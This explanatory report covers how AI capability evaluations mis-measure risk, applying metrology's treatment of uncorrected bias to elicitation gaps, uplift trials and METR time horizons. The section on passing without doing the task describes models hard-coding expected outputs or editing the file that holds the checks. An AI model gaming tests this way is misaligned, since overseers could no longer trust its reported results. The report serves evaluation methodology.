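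On written tasks, an answer can score higher merely because it looks better. In OpenAI's trial, people with GPT-4 gave more complete answers. But models tend to write at length, and people who search the internet don't always write down everything they find, so OpenAI could not tell how much of the gain came from knowing more and how much from writing more. Even a correct answer only shows that someone had access to information, which is not enough to make a weapon.

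Some comparisons with experts also favor the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that novices using models beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the question sets.

A deadline can make a trial overstate uplift when the model only saves time. If everyone would eventually succeed, but those with the model finish in six weeks and the rest in ten, a trial that stops after eight weeks will record 100% success with the model and 0% without it. A trial of ten weeks or more would find no difference in success rates. Participants also know whether they have the model, and those who do may try harder because they expect it to help.

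In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected much of the laboratory gain not to carry over into real attacks. After they learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. METR reports that several people also lowered their estimates somewhat.

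### When the people who benefit most stay away

Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial comparable, but the participants may still differ from other people who use AI. METR had this problem in its experiments on software developers, who submit tasks from their own work, some of which are randomly chosen to be done without AI. The first experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up whose raw data suggest that newer tools speed developers up, but METR believes the true effect was probably larger. Some developers had declined to take part, or had held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to save them time and did not want to risk having to work without it.

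Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours, and AI halves the time for five of them. With AI, the whole list takes 15 hours instead of 20, a saving of 25%. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the remaining seven take 12 hours instead of 14, and the experiment measures a saving of 14%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the developer held back the tasks before assignment.

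METR's second problem was measuring time, because many developers now run several AI agents at once. If a developer completes two tasks side by side in two hours, the records may show two hours for each task, or four in total. METR now considers this form of the experiment unreliable and is changing the design and exploring other methods, such as automated analysis of the agents' work records.

Biology trials may have a similar selection problem. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment, which ruled out people unwilling to give up AI for eight weeks of laboratory sessions. If those people are also the most skilled at using AI, the trial will understate what skilled users can do, but nobody has measured how many stayed away. The participants may also have been more capable than typical novices, since half came from biological fields and all had volunteered for weeks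 of laboratory work. That would probably raise success in both groups, but its effect on the difference between them is unclear.

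## How does metrology treat a known bias that has not been corrected?

Weak scaffolds, small inference budgets and inexperienced trial participants all tend to lower a measured result. The standard rule in metrology, the science of measurement, is to estimate a known bias, correct the result for it, and include any doubt about the correction in the stated uncertainty. The rule comes from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which laboratories in many countries follow. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes the current text as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the same text as *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008) and confirmed it in August 2025.

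If a certified 20 kg weight reads 18 kg on average on the airline scale, the scale reads 2 kg low and the clerk should add 2 kg to every reading. This correction has a standard uncertainty (an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation) of, say, 0.1 kg, and the random error in a single weighing has a standard uncertainty of 0.3 kg. Metrologists combine the two in quadrature, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares: √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32 kg. They then multiply the result by a coverage factor k to get the expanded uncertainty. With k = 2, a reading of 22 kg becomes 24 ± 0.6 kg, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time if the errors follow a normal distribution. Correcting the bias moves the centre of the interval by 2 kg, and the bias affects the width only through the 0.1 kg uncertainty in its correction.

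JCGM acknowledges that an unrecognised bias still makes a result wrong, even though nobody can allow for it. Under-elicitation is an awkward case because testers often know that it is present and which way it pushes the score, but not by how much.

### Why laboratories leave a bias uncorrected

Correcting a known bias can be impossible or cost more than it is worth. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) describes a factory instrument whose readings change with temperature. It has no temperature sensor and its software is locked, so the user cannot correct the readings but can change the limits for accepting a part. The paper also describes a manufacturer whose position indicators all read about 0.5% high. The customer needs accuracy only to 1%, so adjusting the production line would waste money.

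Sometimes a laboratory does not understand a bias well enough to correct it. *Treatment of uncorrected bias*, from the US standards institute NIST, covers biases that a laboratory has documented but cannot explain or reproduce, and advises reporting the measurement as taken and adjusting the uncertainty. Eurachem's *Treatment of an observed bias*, a leaflet for analytical chemists, sets stricter conditions for correction. The laboratory must be able to determine the size of the bias reliably, and the correction must suit every sample that the method is meant for. A correction based on an unreliable estimate may increase the uncertainty.

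An elicitation gap would often fail both conditions. Its size is hard to determine and varies between models, since the scaffold that works best for one model may work badly for the next. A developer that measured a 12-point gap on last year's model therefore cannot simply add 12 points to this year's score.

Eurachem also describes methods that have zero bias by definition, because the method defines the quantity being measured. If a regulator defined capability as the score with a particular scaffold and budget, a higher score from a better scaffold would not show that the original score was wrong. Only mistakes in following the procedure would count as bias. But the threshold would then no longer be about what an attacker could do with the model.

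In the Guide, JCGM advises against enlarging the uncertainty instead of correcting a known bias, except in very special circumstances, and warns against confusing an uncertainty with a safety limit. Taylor and Kuyatt, in *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*, strongly recommend correction but accept that limited resources can prevent it.

Appendix F of the Guide deals with one such circumstance, in which a sensor's bias varies over its range and working out a separate correction for every reading would be too expensive. Some laboratories then leave the readings uncorrected and add the largest bias to the largest expanded uncertainty. JCGM prefers that they still correct the readings, using a single average correction. If a thermometer reads 0.2 °C low at the bottom of its range and 0.6 °C low at the top, with a steady change in between, the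 laboratory adds 0.4 °C to every reading. It counts the remaining error, up to 0.2 °C either way, as a standard uncertainty of 0.12 °C.

### Three ways to include the bias

Phillips and colleagues wrote their paper because some manufacturers were treating a known bias like any other source of uncertainty. They compared this practice with two alternatives. In the formulas below, u is the standard uncertainty the result would have after correction, including any doubt about the correction, and δ (delta) is the bias, which is negative if the instrument reads low. "RSS" stands for root sum of squares.

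| Method | Expanded uncertainty | How often the interval holds the true value, if k = 2 and the bias is 2u |
|---|---|---|
| RSSu: add the bias in quadrature, then multiply by k | ± k√(u² + δ²) | nearly 100% |
| RSSU: multiply by k, then add the bias in quadrature | ± √(k²u² + δ²) | under 80% |
| SUMU: add the bias with its sign | ku − δ above the reading, ku + δ below it | 95% |

SUMU sets any negative limit to zero, so the interval always includes the reading itself. Phillips and colleagues added this condition because a negative limit could confuse users, and accepted that it makes the interval somewhat wider.

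The coverage figures depend on how much room each method leaves for random error. Suppose an instrument reads low by 2u. To reach the true value, the interval must extend 2u above the reading to make up for the bias and another 2u to allow for random error. RSSU extends only 2.83u, which leaves 0.83u for random error. RSSu extends 4.47u in both directions, which is more than enough above the reading and mostly unnecessary below it. SUMU extends 4u above the reading and not at all below it. An interval that ignored the bias would extend 2u and contain the true value only half the time.

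RSSU's coverage falls as the bias grows. With a bias of 10u, its interval extends 10.2u on each side, so it contains the true value only about 58% of the time. SUMU's coverage stays at 95% until the bias exceeds ku. Above that, SUMU is slightly conservative, with coverage of up to about 98%.

An interval that is too wide can also lead a factory to reject good parts. A factory that wants to be sure its parts meet a specification accepts only those whose readings are inside the limits by at least the uncertainty. Phillips and colleagues consider a case in which the uncertainty interval would take up 25% of the permitted range if the factory corrected the bias. With an uncorrected bias of 4u, the interval takes up 37.5% under SUMU, 56% under RSSU and more than 100% under RSSu, so under RSSu the factory would have to reject every part. In a capability test, an interval that is too wide would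 similarly cause more false alarms.

In one of their worked examples, a machine inspects parts about 100 mm long. The operator checks it against a reference standard, an object of known length, and finds that the average of 15 measurements is 4.0 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) too low. Three sources contribute to the uncertainty:

- The length of the reference standard has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 micrometres.
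- The 15 measurements have a standard deviation of 3.0, so their average has a standard uncertainty of 3.0/√15, or 0.8.
- All other sources together contribute 5.0.

Added in quadrature, these give u = 5.3 micrometres. With k = 2 and δ = −4.0, the interval extends 10.6 + 4.0 = 14.6 micrometres above the reading and 10.6 − 4.0 = 6.6 below it. Adding 4.0 to the reading and applying ± 10.6 would have given the same interval.

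Anyone who changes the coverage factor has to recalculate the limits, because the factor multiplies only the random part and not the bias. With k = 1, the upper limit is 5.3 + 4.0 = 9.3 micrometres above the reading. With k = 2, it is 5.3 + 8.0 = 13.3 micrometres. Doubling the k = 1 limit would wrongly double the bias too, giving 18.6 micrometres.

### The running example with the gap included

In the running example from the discussion of confidence intervals, a model succeeds at 40% of 200 tasks, with a standard error of 3.5 points, and the threshold is 50%. Assume for now that the testers know the elicitation gap to be 12 points, so δ = −12. The intervals below are two-sided with k = 2, so their upper limits are slightly higher than the earlier one-sided rule would give. That rule put the limit at 45.7% with no allowance for the gap.

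| Treatment of the gap | Calculation, in percentage points | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 40 ± 2 × 3.5 | 33 to 47% |
| RSSu | 40 ± 2√(3.5² + 12²) | 15 to 65% |
| RSSU | 40 ± √(6.9² + 12²) | 26 to 54% |
| SUMU | 40 + (6.9 + 12), with nothing below | 40 to 59% |
| SUMU, if the gap is uncertain by 5 points | 40 + (12.2 + 12), − (12.2 − 12) | 40 to 64% |

All three methods raise the upper limit above the threshold, so the developer can no longer conclude that the model is below it. But the intervals are not equally reliable. If the true success rate is 52% and the testers repeat the whole test many times, the interval that ignores the gap will contain the true rate about 7% of the time, the RSSU interval about 70%, the SUMU interval 98%, and the RSSu interval practically always.

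RSSu gives a strange lower limit. The testers know that weak elicitation has lowered the score, yet when they account for this with RSSu, they conclude that the true rate might be as low as 15%, when the score alone suggested at least 33%. A below-threshold verdict depends on the upper limit, not the lower one, and the methods can disagree about the upper limit enough to change the verdict. If the gap were 5 points, the upper limit would be 48.5% with RSSU and 51.9% with SUMU, so the model would pass under RSSU but not under SUMU.

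Nobody would know the gap exactly, so the last row of the table adds a standard uncertainty of 5 points for it. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the gap is between 7 and 17 points. The same 5 points could also mean that every value from about 3 to 21 is equally likely, since Taylor and Kuyatt convert such a range into a standard uncertainty by dividing half its width by √3. Including this uncertainty raises the combined standard uncertainty to √(3.5² + 5²) = 6.1 points and the upper limit from 59% to 64%.

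Running more tasks would barely lower this limit. With 2,000 attempts, the combined uncertainty would still be 5.1 points and the upper limit 62%. To narrow the interval much further, the testers would have to learn more about the gap.

The Guide also covers errors that can go in only one direction. In a titration, a chemist adds a reagent to a solution until a signal shows that the reaction is complete, which always takes slightly more reagent than the reaction needed. The Guide recommends assuming a probability distribution for the excess, subtracting the average excess, and counting the standard deviation as uncertainty. If every excess from zero to some maximum is equally likely, the correction is half the maximum and the standard uncertainty is 0.29 times the maximum.

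A tester could treat under-elicitation the same way. If the gap is somewhere between 0 and 24 points, the correction is 12 points, with a standard uncertainty of 6.9. The corrected result is 52%, with an interval of about 37 to 67%. However, a chemist can judge the largest likely excess from experience with the equipment, while a tester who chose 24 points would be guessing how much better the best undiscovered method is.

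### Several biases at once

A measurement can have several known biases, some of which partly cancel. Phillips and colleagues add the biases with their signs and combine their uncertainties in quadrature. Suppose the machine that reads 4.0 micrometres low stands on a factory floor that averages 25 °C, above the standard temperature of 20 °C. The part expands more than the machine's scale, which makes the reading 6.5 micrometres too high. The operator calculates this second bias from the material properties instead of measuring it. The net bias is −4.0 + 6.5 = +2.5 micrometres. The uncertainties, 5.3 and 8.0, combine to 9.6. Doubling this and accounting for the net bias gives an interval that extends 16.7 micrometres above the reading and 21.7 below it.

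Two estimated biases may partly describe the same error, so adding them would count the shared part twice. In another example, an accessory on the machine appears to add a bias of −2.0 micrometres, but between 30% and 50% of this is already included in the −4.0. Phillips and colleagues take the middle of the range and remove 40% of the new bias, leaving −1.2. The net bias becomes +1.3 micrometres. The overlap could be up to 0.2 micrometres larger or smaller than they assume, so they also include a standard uncertainty of 0.12.

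The same calculation would work for the parts of an elicitation gap. Suppose a poor scaffold lowers a model's score by 8 points when tested separately, and a small token budget lowers it by 7. A better scaffold wastes fewer tokens, so some of the loss blamed on the budget is due to the scaffold. If the overlap is between 2 and 4 points, the tester subtracts the midpoint, 3, from the total of 15 and gets a gap of 12 points.

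But the parts of a gap can also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A larger budget may not help an agent that stops early, as Fulcrum Research's agents did, but may help a lot once a better scaffold keeps the agent working. Separate experiments might then show a gain of 8 points from the scaffold and none from the budget, even though changing both would add 15. The overlap here is negative, and a tester who looked only for double counting would underestimate the gap.

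Uncertainties can also be correlated. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors against the same standard, whose resistance is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. Any error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values by the same amount, so the total is uncertain by 1 ohm. Combining the ten uncertainties in quadrature, as if they were independent, would give only 0.32 ohm. A developer could make the same mistake when averaging ten benchmarks run with the same scaffold. If the scaffold's effect is uncertain by 5 points and the error is the same on all ten benchmarks, the average is also uncertain by 5 points, but treating the errors as independent would give 1.6.

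### Correcting compared with widening the interval

O'Donnell and Hibbert (2005), in *Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty*, compared strategies for treating bias in chemical analysis, using a simulation with 125,000 iterations over a range of biases. Some strategies corrected the result, others enlarged the uncertainty, and some acted only when the bias was statistically significant. They judged each strategy by how often its interval contained the true value. Estimating the bias and always correcting for it was consistently the best strategy.

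For laboratories that enlarge the uncertainty instead, they recommend adding the size of the bias to the expanded uncertainty on both sides, ku + |δ|. In the running example, this gives 40 ± 18.9%, or 21 to 59%. SUMU gives the same upper limit, so the verdict would be the same.

The word "always" matters because many laboratories first check whether a bias is significant. A common rule is to count a bias only if it is more than twice its own standard uncertainty. Suppose the testers estimate the elicitation gap at 8 points, with a standard uncertainty of 5. Because 8 is less than 10, a laboratory following this rule would ignore the gap and report 33 to 47%. If the testers correct for it anyway, they get 48%, with an interval of 36 to 60%. Only the uncorrected result puts the model safely below the threshold. Treating a non-significant gap as zero is particularly unwise when the testers already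 know the direction of the error.

An imprecise correction can still be useful. Eurachem considers a correction worthwhile if its uncertainty is smaller than the uncertainty from leaving the bias uncorrected. If the true gap is 12 points, correcting with an estimate that is typically wrong by 5 points, in either direction, leaves a much smaller error than making no correction. The benefit disappears if the estimate is typically wrong by 12 points or more.

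### The dispute in medical laboratories

Medical laboratories sometimes know that a test is biased but are not allowed to change the results they report. *Calibration*, a review of errors in medical tests, reports an estimate that small biases in calcium tests, of 0.1 to 0.5 mg/dL, could cost between $60 million and $199 million a year in the United States.

ISO/TS 20914, an international guide for these laboratories, appeared in 2019. Westgard (2021), in *Uncertainty in How to Calculate Measurement Uncertainty*, explains that it has formulas for three situations: the laboratory knows only its random error, it also knows the uncertainty of its calibration, or it has corrected a bias as well. Westgard points out that the guide has no formula for a bias that is large enough to matter medically and that the laboratory can neither remove nor correct.

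Rigo-Bonnin, Díaz-Troyano and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the measurement uncertainty and practical suggestion for the description*, use the RSSu method to include an uncorrected bias in the uncertainty. They square the bias, add it to the other squared uncertainties, take the square root of the sum, and multiply it by 2. If a laboratory has measured the bias with a certified reference material, they advise correcting the results. If it has only ordinary quality-control samples or comparisons with other laboratories, they advise against correction and include the bias in the uncertainty instead.

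Bayat (2022), in *It's time to talk about bias*, objects to treating a bias as a spread, because a bias is a shift. He gives the example of a man who normally arrives at work at 8:00, give or take 10 minutes, and one day leaves home an hour late. He will arrive at about 9:00. If he adds the hour in quadrature instead, he will tell a friend to expect him between 5:20 and 10:40, even though leaving late cannot make him arrive early.

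Bayat's main case is a test for the enzyme GGT that read 8.85% too high. The researchers who evaluated it included the bias in the standard uncertainty, which came to 9.14%. This exceeded the maximum acceptable value of 6.68%, so the test failed. Without the bias, the standard uncertainty was 2.28%, and the test would have met even the stricter target of 4.45%. For a patient with a reading of 200 units per litre, including the bias in the uncertainty gives an interval of 163 to 237. Correcting for the bias instead gives 174 to 191, which is less than a quarter as wide and entirely below the reading.

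Bayat doesn't want laboratories to approve a test by overlooking its bias, and prefers a measure that subtracts the bias from the total error allowed and compares the remainder with the random error. Westgard suggests leaving the reported result alone and shifting only its interval. This is SUMU without the condition that the interval must include the reading. If an instrument has no random error and reads exactly 10 units high, a reading of 110 means the true value is 100. Westgard's interval shrinks to exactly 100, while the RSSu interval runs from 90.4 to 129.6.

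*The top-down approach to measurement uncertainty* compares formulas from several organisations, which calculate the contribution of bias in different ways. *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty results calculated by two different methods*, a study of alcohol tests, compares a calculation that includes the uncertainty of the bias with one that leaves it out, as ISO/TS 20914 permits when a laboratory finds no significant bias. Theodorsson (2026), in *Peer Review of "Investigating the Variable Component of the Systematic Error"*, writes that constant and intermittent bias have been a challenge for more than 200 years.

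For a capability test, Bayat and Westgard have the better argument when the testers can reasonably estimate the gap. The direction of the gap is usually known, so there is no reason to extend the interval downwards to account for it. Rigo-Bonnin and colleagues have a point when the evidence is poor, because an exact shift would then imply that the testers know more than they do. But SUMU can allow for poor evidence with a larger u, such as the 5-point uncertainty in the running example, and still keep the direction of the error.

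Phillips and colleagues also recommend stating the bias and the standard uncertainty separately, alongside the final interval, so that others can use them in their own calculations. This would be especially useful for capability tests, because the gap depends on who is using the model. A developer could publish the measured score of 40%, its standard error of 3.5 points and an estimated gap of 12 ± 5 points for a skilled group. A government worried about a better-resourced attacker could then substitute its own estimate of the gap.

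### The missing reference standard

All these methods require an estimate of the bias, which usually comes from a reference standard. As Rigo-Bonnin and colleagues explain, a medical laboratory can estimate its bias by repeatedly measuring a material with a certified value and subtracting that value from the average result. Ideally the material is "commutable", meaning it behaves in the test as a patient's sample would.

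AI capability has no such standard. The equivalent would be a model that had a known success rate when used by a particular kind of attacker, and that responded to prompts, tools and larger budgets as the tested model does. Testers have to rely on substitutes, which a later section examines. The 12-point gap in the running example was an assumption, and the verdict depends on it. Under SUMU, the upper limit is 49%, just below the threshold, if the assumed gap is 2 points, and 67% if it is 20 points.

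## Which errors make a model look more capable than it is, and can they cancel the gap?

Leaked test questions, faulty scoring and unrealistically easy settings make a model look more capable than it is. If these errors happened to equal the elicitation gap, a test with weak elicitation would still give the right score. But a developer can rely on this only if both errors affect the same quantity and somebody has estimated the size of each. Without those estimates, errors that inflate the score only make the result less certain.

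### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions and answers, for instance because someone posted them on a website. The model can then recall an answer without being able to work it out, and will do worse on new questions of the same kind. If a model has seen solutions to a tenth of the tasks in a test and always gets those right, but can solve only 40% of the rest, it scores 46% instead of 40%.

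Training can also raise a score without the model seeing the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's time-horizon tasks are public, so a developer can train a model on similar tasks, perhaps inadvertently. In 2025, the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, and only 14 tasks were in that range. Learning to do two more of them would have raised a model's success rate on those tasks by 14 percentage points. A commenter replied that six years of earlier results and similar trends in other data also support the time-horizon trend. That is a reasonable defence of the trend, but a threshold verdict depends on one model's score.

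### Passing without doing the task

A scoring program usually checks a few signs of success, such as whether the model's code produces the expected output. A model can pass these checks without doing the work, by copying the expected output into its code or editing the file that contains the checks.

Testers who find such cases have to decide how to count them. Suppose a model succeeds in 100 of 200 attempts but cheated in 20 of those successes. Its score is 50% if the testers leave the result alone, 44% if they discard the 20 attempts and 40% if they count them as failures. If the capability threshold is 50%, that choice could determine whether the model reaches it. The strictest count isn't necessarily the most accurate, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting every shortcut as a failure could therefore make the score understate the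 model's capability instead of overstating it.

Scoring programs also accept honest work that is not good enough. According to the summary *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, for poor quality or broken conventions. At that rate, a model that scores 60% would produce acceptable code for only 30% of the problems. The score may therefore overstate the model's value to an employer without overstating its value to an attacker, who probably doesn't care whether the code follows a project's conventions.

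### Reporting the highest score

Chance raises some scores and lowers others, so the highest of several scores is probably one that chance has raised. Suppose testers try five prompts, each on a separate set of 200 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 40% with every prompt. The highest score will be about 44% on average, or about 45% with ten prompts. Testing the highest-scoring prompt again on new tasks removes this error.

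For five prompts, the average excess is 1.16 standard errors, so it shrinks as the test grows, unlike an elicitation gap. With 2,000 tasks per prompt, it would be only 1.3 points.

If a model crashes a program, the crash is real however many attempts it took. A success rate based on the best of several attempts at such a task is misleading only if the actor has fewer attempts than the test allowed or cannot tell which one worked.

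*The Capability Frontier*, a study of 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, tries to correct for both understating and overstating capability. Benchmarks usually report one run of one model, which understates what people could achieve with several models and runs, but taking the highest of many noisy results overstates it. After correcting for this overstatement, the study found that choosing the best model for each question reduced errors by 54% compared with the best single model at the same cost. Allowing repeated runs as well reduced them by 82%.

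The 82% in the paper's subtitle refers to errors, although the subtitle describes it as the share of model performance that benchmarks miss. If the best single model answered 80% of questions correctly, the two corrections would raise this to about 91% and 96%. These gains assume that somebody always picks the right model and the right answer, so they are closer to an upper limit for someone who can check answers than to an estimate for a novice. Part of the gain also comes from models other than the one a developer is testing. Still, the underestimate remained after correcting for lucky results.

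### Telling the model when it is right

In their token-budget experiments, McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. Repeated submissions improved performance on all five benchmarks in the main experiment, so counting only the first submission lowers the solve rate. Counting only the last submission also lowers it when a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who has to act on a single answer would get one of these lower rates.

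Telling models whether each submission was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, where they could use this feedback to guide their search. Feedback also makes guessing worthwhile. A model could pass any multiple-choice question by trying every option, but McFadyen and colleagues had removed such questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

Allowing many submissions also gives a faulty grader more chances to make a mistake. Another language model graded the answers on Humanity's Last Exam. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, and its mistakes are independent, there is an 18% chance that it will accept at least one of twenty different wrong answers. In a run with feedback, the attempt would then end and count as a success.

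Testing a model with feedback can overstate its capability if the actor would not get similar feedback in practice. All of the study's hacking results came from runs with feedback, which seems mostly fair because an intruder can usually see whether a break-in has worked. But a person who asks how to carry out a chemical reaction may learn that the answer was wrong only after weeks in a laboratory.

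### Settings that are easier than real life

A hacking exercise may have a single planted flaw and nobody watching for intruders. A real attacker may have to find a way in, avoid detection and keep access long enough to do damage. If a model succeeds at 40% of exercises and would get past each of these three extra obstacles 80% of the time, its success rate against real targets is about 20%. Trials that give human participants a laboratory and materials can overstate danger in the same way.

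Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first objects that the tasks behind METR's time horizons are unrealistic. Defenders of METR point out that other benchmarks show similar trends. In a reply at Transformer, the article's author argues that those benchmarks share many of the same problems. Their tasks are also unrealistic, many of their human completion times are guesses, and developers fine-tune models for all of them. If so, agreement between the benchmarks is weak evidence for the trend, just as ten tests run with the same poor scaffold would agree but all be wrong.

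### Tasks chosen because a computer can score them

Testers prefer tasks that can be scored automatically, because automatic scoring is cheap and consistent. Developers prefer them too, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of success. The tests therefore concentrate on the kind of work that models have been trained on most.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. It finds no acceleration on WeirdML, which uses a setup that recent training had not focused on, but there was too little earlier data to be confident.

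METR tested some of this harder work in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post covers models' ability to speed up AI research, which its full title describes as "getting harder to measure". METR included longer programming tasks and tasks that require judgment and have no quick way to check an answer. In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

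The results on checkable tasks were very different. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models are also improving at judgment. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to estimate how far behind models are or how quickly they will catch up.

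A few steps that need judgment can greatly reduce a model's chance of completing a project. If a research project has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the project 60% of the time. If three of those steps need judgment and the model gets each of them right only half the time, it completes the project 9% of the time. A tester who had measured only checkable steps would expect 60%.

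This error matters most for thresholds on AI research, where someone has to choose which experiments are worth running. It matters less for hacking, where the attacker's goal is often checkable. Testers cannot yet calculate a correction from a description of the task. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for properties that would explain why models are much better at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, mainly because of limitations in the data and method.

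### Errors in the measuring stick

A time horizon can be wrong even if the model's successes and failures are recorded perfectly, because it also depends on how long the tasks take people. If a task that takes a skilled person five hours is labeled as taking ten, a model that completes it gets credit for ten hours of work. A two-hour label would give the model too little credit.

As Nguyen and Fithian explain, METR usually had about four people attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. The times for long tasks, which matter most for recent models, are the least certain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal reports that most times in the November suite are also estimates.

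ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider.
- If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23 hours.
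- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up after eight hours would have needed longer than that, but an average of successful attempts leaves this out.

The trend was much more stable, and the horizon doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the time labels on those tasks would be too short, and the newest models' measured horizons would be too low.

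The method of calculation can introduce errors too. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) describes a curve with only two adjustable numbers, roughly its position and its steepness. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and may cross the 80% line at a shorter task length, which would lower the model's 80% horizon despite the improvement. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR considers it fairly unlikely that results would move outside their existing confidence intervals if difficulty for AI were allowed to differ from human time. But those intervals are very wide. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of 12.

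A different definition of time horizon can also make progress look faster. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the length of the longest tasks on which it is more reliable than the people METR tested, who also fail long tasks. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

### The argument that scores overstate the danger

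Some critics believe the upward errors are far larger than the elicitation gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as 16 minutes and 9 minutes, so the extrapolated horizons would be roughly 9 and 6 hours. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found that its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original tasks.

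If a test overstated a model's horizon by a factor of 33, correcting a sevenfold error from a small token budget would still leave the estimate far too high. Naam's comparison is strong evidence that a horizon of several hours does not mean a company can hand the model every job of that length.

It is weaker evidence about misuse. Employees need help with whatever their job requires, while an attacker can choose targets and methods that suit the model. An attacker may not need 80% reliability either. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tries 100 targets has an 87% chance of getting into at least one. Repeated attempts are less practical when failure has serious consequences, as in a biological project where each failed experiment takes weeks or attracts attention. The low internal figures could also contain an elicitation gap of their own, since employees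 have little reason to build a new scaffold for every request.

Past forecasts are another reason not to discount high scores too quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January forecast that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, considered the forecast much too conservative. This shows that people underestimated how fast scores would rise, but it isn't evidence of how much harm a model with a given score could do.

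### Do the errors cancel?

Opposite errors can cancel if they affect the same quantity. Contamination, cheating and lucky results raise the same success rate on the test tasks that weak elicitation lowers. In the running example, a model scores 40% on a test with a threshold of 50%. If the testers estimate that leaked answers added 5 points and weak elicitation removed 12, they can correct for both errors, as metrologists do, by subtracting 5 and adding 12, which gives a score of 47%.

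Easy settings instead affect how well success on test tasks predicts success against real targets. A developer may already have allowed for this by setting the threshold at 50% on the exercises, knowing that real attacks would succeed less often. If it then used the easy setting as a reason to ignore the elicitation gap, it would count the same allowance twice.

The errors must also cancel for the model in question, not just on average. Suppose two models each score 40%. Leaked answers raised the first model's score by 12 points, so its true rate is 28%. Weak elicitation lowered the second model's score by 12 points, so its true rate is 52%. The average error is zero, but if the threshold is between 40% and 52%, the evaluation wrongly places the second model below it.

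If the testers do not know how large the errors are, each possible error adds uncertainty. The table assumes that every size in a stated range is equally likely and that the errors are independent. As before, the random error has a standard uncertainty of 3.5 points, and the intervals use k = 2.

| Errors considered | Corrected score | Standard uncertainty | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 40% | 3.5 points | 33 to 47% |
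| Elicitation gap of 0 to 24 points | 52% | 7.7 points | 37 to 67% |
| Upward error of 0 to 24 points | 28% | 7.7 points | 13 to 43% |
| Both of these | 40% | 10.4 points | 19 to 61% |
| Gap of 0 to 24 points, upward error of 0 to 10 | 47% | 8.3 points | 30 to 64% |

When both errors have the same range, the corrected score returns to 40%, but the interval is three times as wide as the original and extends well past the threshold. The chance that the true rate is above 50% rises from about 0.2% with random error alone to about 18% when both unknown errors are included. A developer that reported 33 to 47% because the errors "probably cancel" would centre the interval correctly but make it too narrow. The centre is correct only because the two ranges are equal, and there is no reason to expect that. In the last row, the upward error is likely to be smaller, so it offsets less than half of the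 gap on average.

Any balance between the errors can also disappear when testers change the test. Adding tasks shrinks the error from reporting the highest score but doesn't change the elicitation gap. A larger token budget may close part of the gap while giving the model more chances to cheat.

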